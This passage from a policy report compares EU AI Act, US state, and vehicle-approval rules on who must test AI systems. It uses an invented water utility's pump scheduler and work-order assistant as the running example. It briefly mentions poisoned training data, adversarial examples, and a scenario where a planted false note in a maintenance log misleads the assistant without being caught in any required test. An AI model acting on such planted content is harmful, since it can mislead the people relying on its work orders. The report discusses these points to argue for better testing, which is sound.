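The pump scheduler is harder to classify. It is meant to make pumping efficient, and the draft excludes tools that only optimise performance or cost, but the scheduler's failure could endanger people if it can drain the tank. A separate low-water switch makes the scheduler more like the pipeline program, so the utility has a legal reason as well as a practical one to install the switch.

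The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also leaves out electricity demand forecasts where other systems handle safety. That may be too lenient, since a wrong forecast can leave a grid short of reserve power even when every safety device works. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

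### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Under the EU AI Act, a company will have to test a high-risk AI system before selling it. Testers must set their measures and probability thresholds in advance, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples "where appropriate". Backup plans and failsafes can count towards robustness. The article doesn't set a number of trials or require testing against attackers who adapt to the defences. Technical standards could add these details, but they are late.

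Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that the Act prescribes "internal control" for infrastructure systems, which doesn't involve an outside assessor. The seller examines its own technical documents and decides whether the system complies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A separate law will cover factory machinery, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to it by the same date.

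Older systems are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a pump scheduler in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. The amendment doesn't make clear whether retraining the model for another town would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

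### How the duties are divided

One company makes the language model behind the invented utility's assistant for drafting work orders, a vendor builds the assistant around the model, and the utility uses it. In the EU, each of the three has different duties.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring red teaming, but it applies to large-scale risks from the model and doesn't cover errors like a false note about a bearing. If the assistant is high-risk, the vendor will have to test it, and the utility will have to follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the system and report serious incidents. Suppliers of the assistant's components will have to give the vendor the information and access it needs, and the July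 amendment adds fines for those who don't.

None of them is clearly required to attack the assistant together with the utility's own maintenance log, so the combination of an old contractor's account and a false note could go undetected in every test the law requires. The utility can close this gap by writing into its contract that a joint test must be run on a copy of its system before it pays.

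US state laws also mostly apply only to the model's maker. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws don't require a water company that only uses such a model to test it.

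Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, an operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard. But the law doesn't require the operator to test the AI or show the policy to an outside expert.

### Approving a car or recalling it

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own new cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act if a defect appears later. Waymo's recalls followed this pattern. States can add their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

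In Europe, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from United Nations regulations, and countries that apply the same regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to test its protections and requires the authority or its technical service to test a sample vehicle. The threats listed in the regulation include false satellite navigation messages. The EU has further approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and the AI Act's requirements will apply to cars through vehicle law.

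Approval lets an outsider look for faults before anybody gets hurt, but a car can pass every test and still encounter conditions that nobody tested, such as a flood. Recalls cover faults that nobody foresaw, but only after they appear in traffic. Software updates make approval harder, because the car on the road may soon differ from the one the authority tested. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires manufacturers to control their updates and to go back to the authority if an update affects something it approved.

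### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing compare AI with other dangerous products. AI safety advocates have criticised the secret US framework, and Semafor notes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or car safety. Before the May draft, some Trump administration officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. European lawmakers justified binding rules by arguing that AI brings its own risks, including poor robustness and vulnerability to attack.

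There is also an economic argument for mandatory testing. A vendor that skips a test saves money, while the town bears most of the loss if the tank runs dry. If testing is voluntary, careful vendors have higher costs than careless ones. The problems the FDA found in applications for radiology software support the case for a requirement.

The White House takes the opposite view and blames "overly burdensome regulation" for holding back innovation. BGR, a lobbying firm, calls a voluntary framework a workable start. The National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order* (2026) asks for rules that suit companies of all sizes and one federal standard to replace differing state laws. Semafor's columnist doubts that anyone can certify a general-purpose model as safe, because such a model has uses in every industry and safety tests depend on learning from past mistakes.

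Europe's delay supports the opponents' case better than any of these statements. The EU made testing compulsory before it had the standards and authorities to support it, and it conceded in its amendment that the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

Some critics of the US framework want to improve it without making it compulsory. Theo Bearman, another IAPS researcher, objects that independent testers have no apparent role in the benchmarking process. Bearman also wants longer access to the models and clear expectations about what developers do with the findings before release.

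The case for requiring tests by law is stronger for an AI that schedules a water utility's pumps than for a general chatbot, because a regulator can define the harm in cubic metres of water. It can require proof that the tank stays above the reserve kept for firefighting when a sensor gets stuck. The regulator should let testers choose the attacks, because attackers will adapt to a fixed list. Small utilities would still need help with the cost, perhaps through a shared test team.

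### Who has to test what

| Rule | Who must test | When | Independent tester? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody, but developers can volunteer their models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The government tests | No, the benchmark is classified |
| NIST's planned profile and the joint guidance | Nobody, since both are voluntary | No fixed date | Not required | Not required |
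| State laws on frontier AI | Large developers assess their models under their own frameworks | In force in California, from 2027 in New York and Illinois | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 | California requires a public summary |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's maker | Since August 2025 | Not required | Not required |
| EU rules for high-risk infrastructure AI | The company that sells the system | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | Not required | No, but the instructions must state the accuracy |
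| Vehicle approval in Europe | The manufacturer and the approval authority | Before sale | Yes | Not as a rule |
| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer certifies its own cars | Before sale, with recalls afterwards | Not required before sale | NHTSA publishes recall reports |
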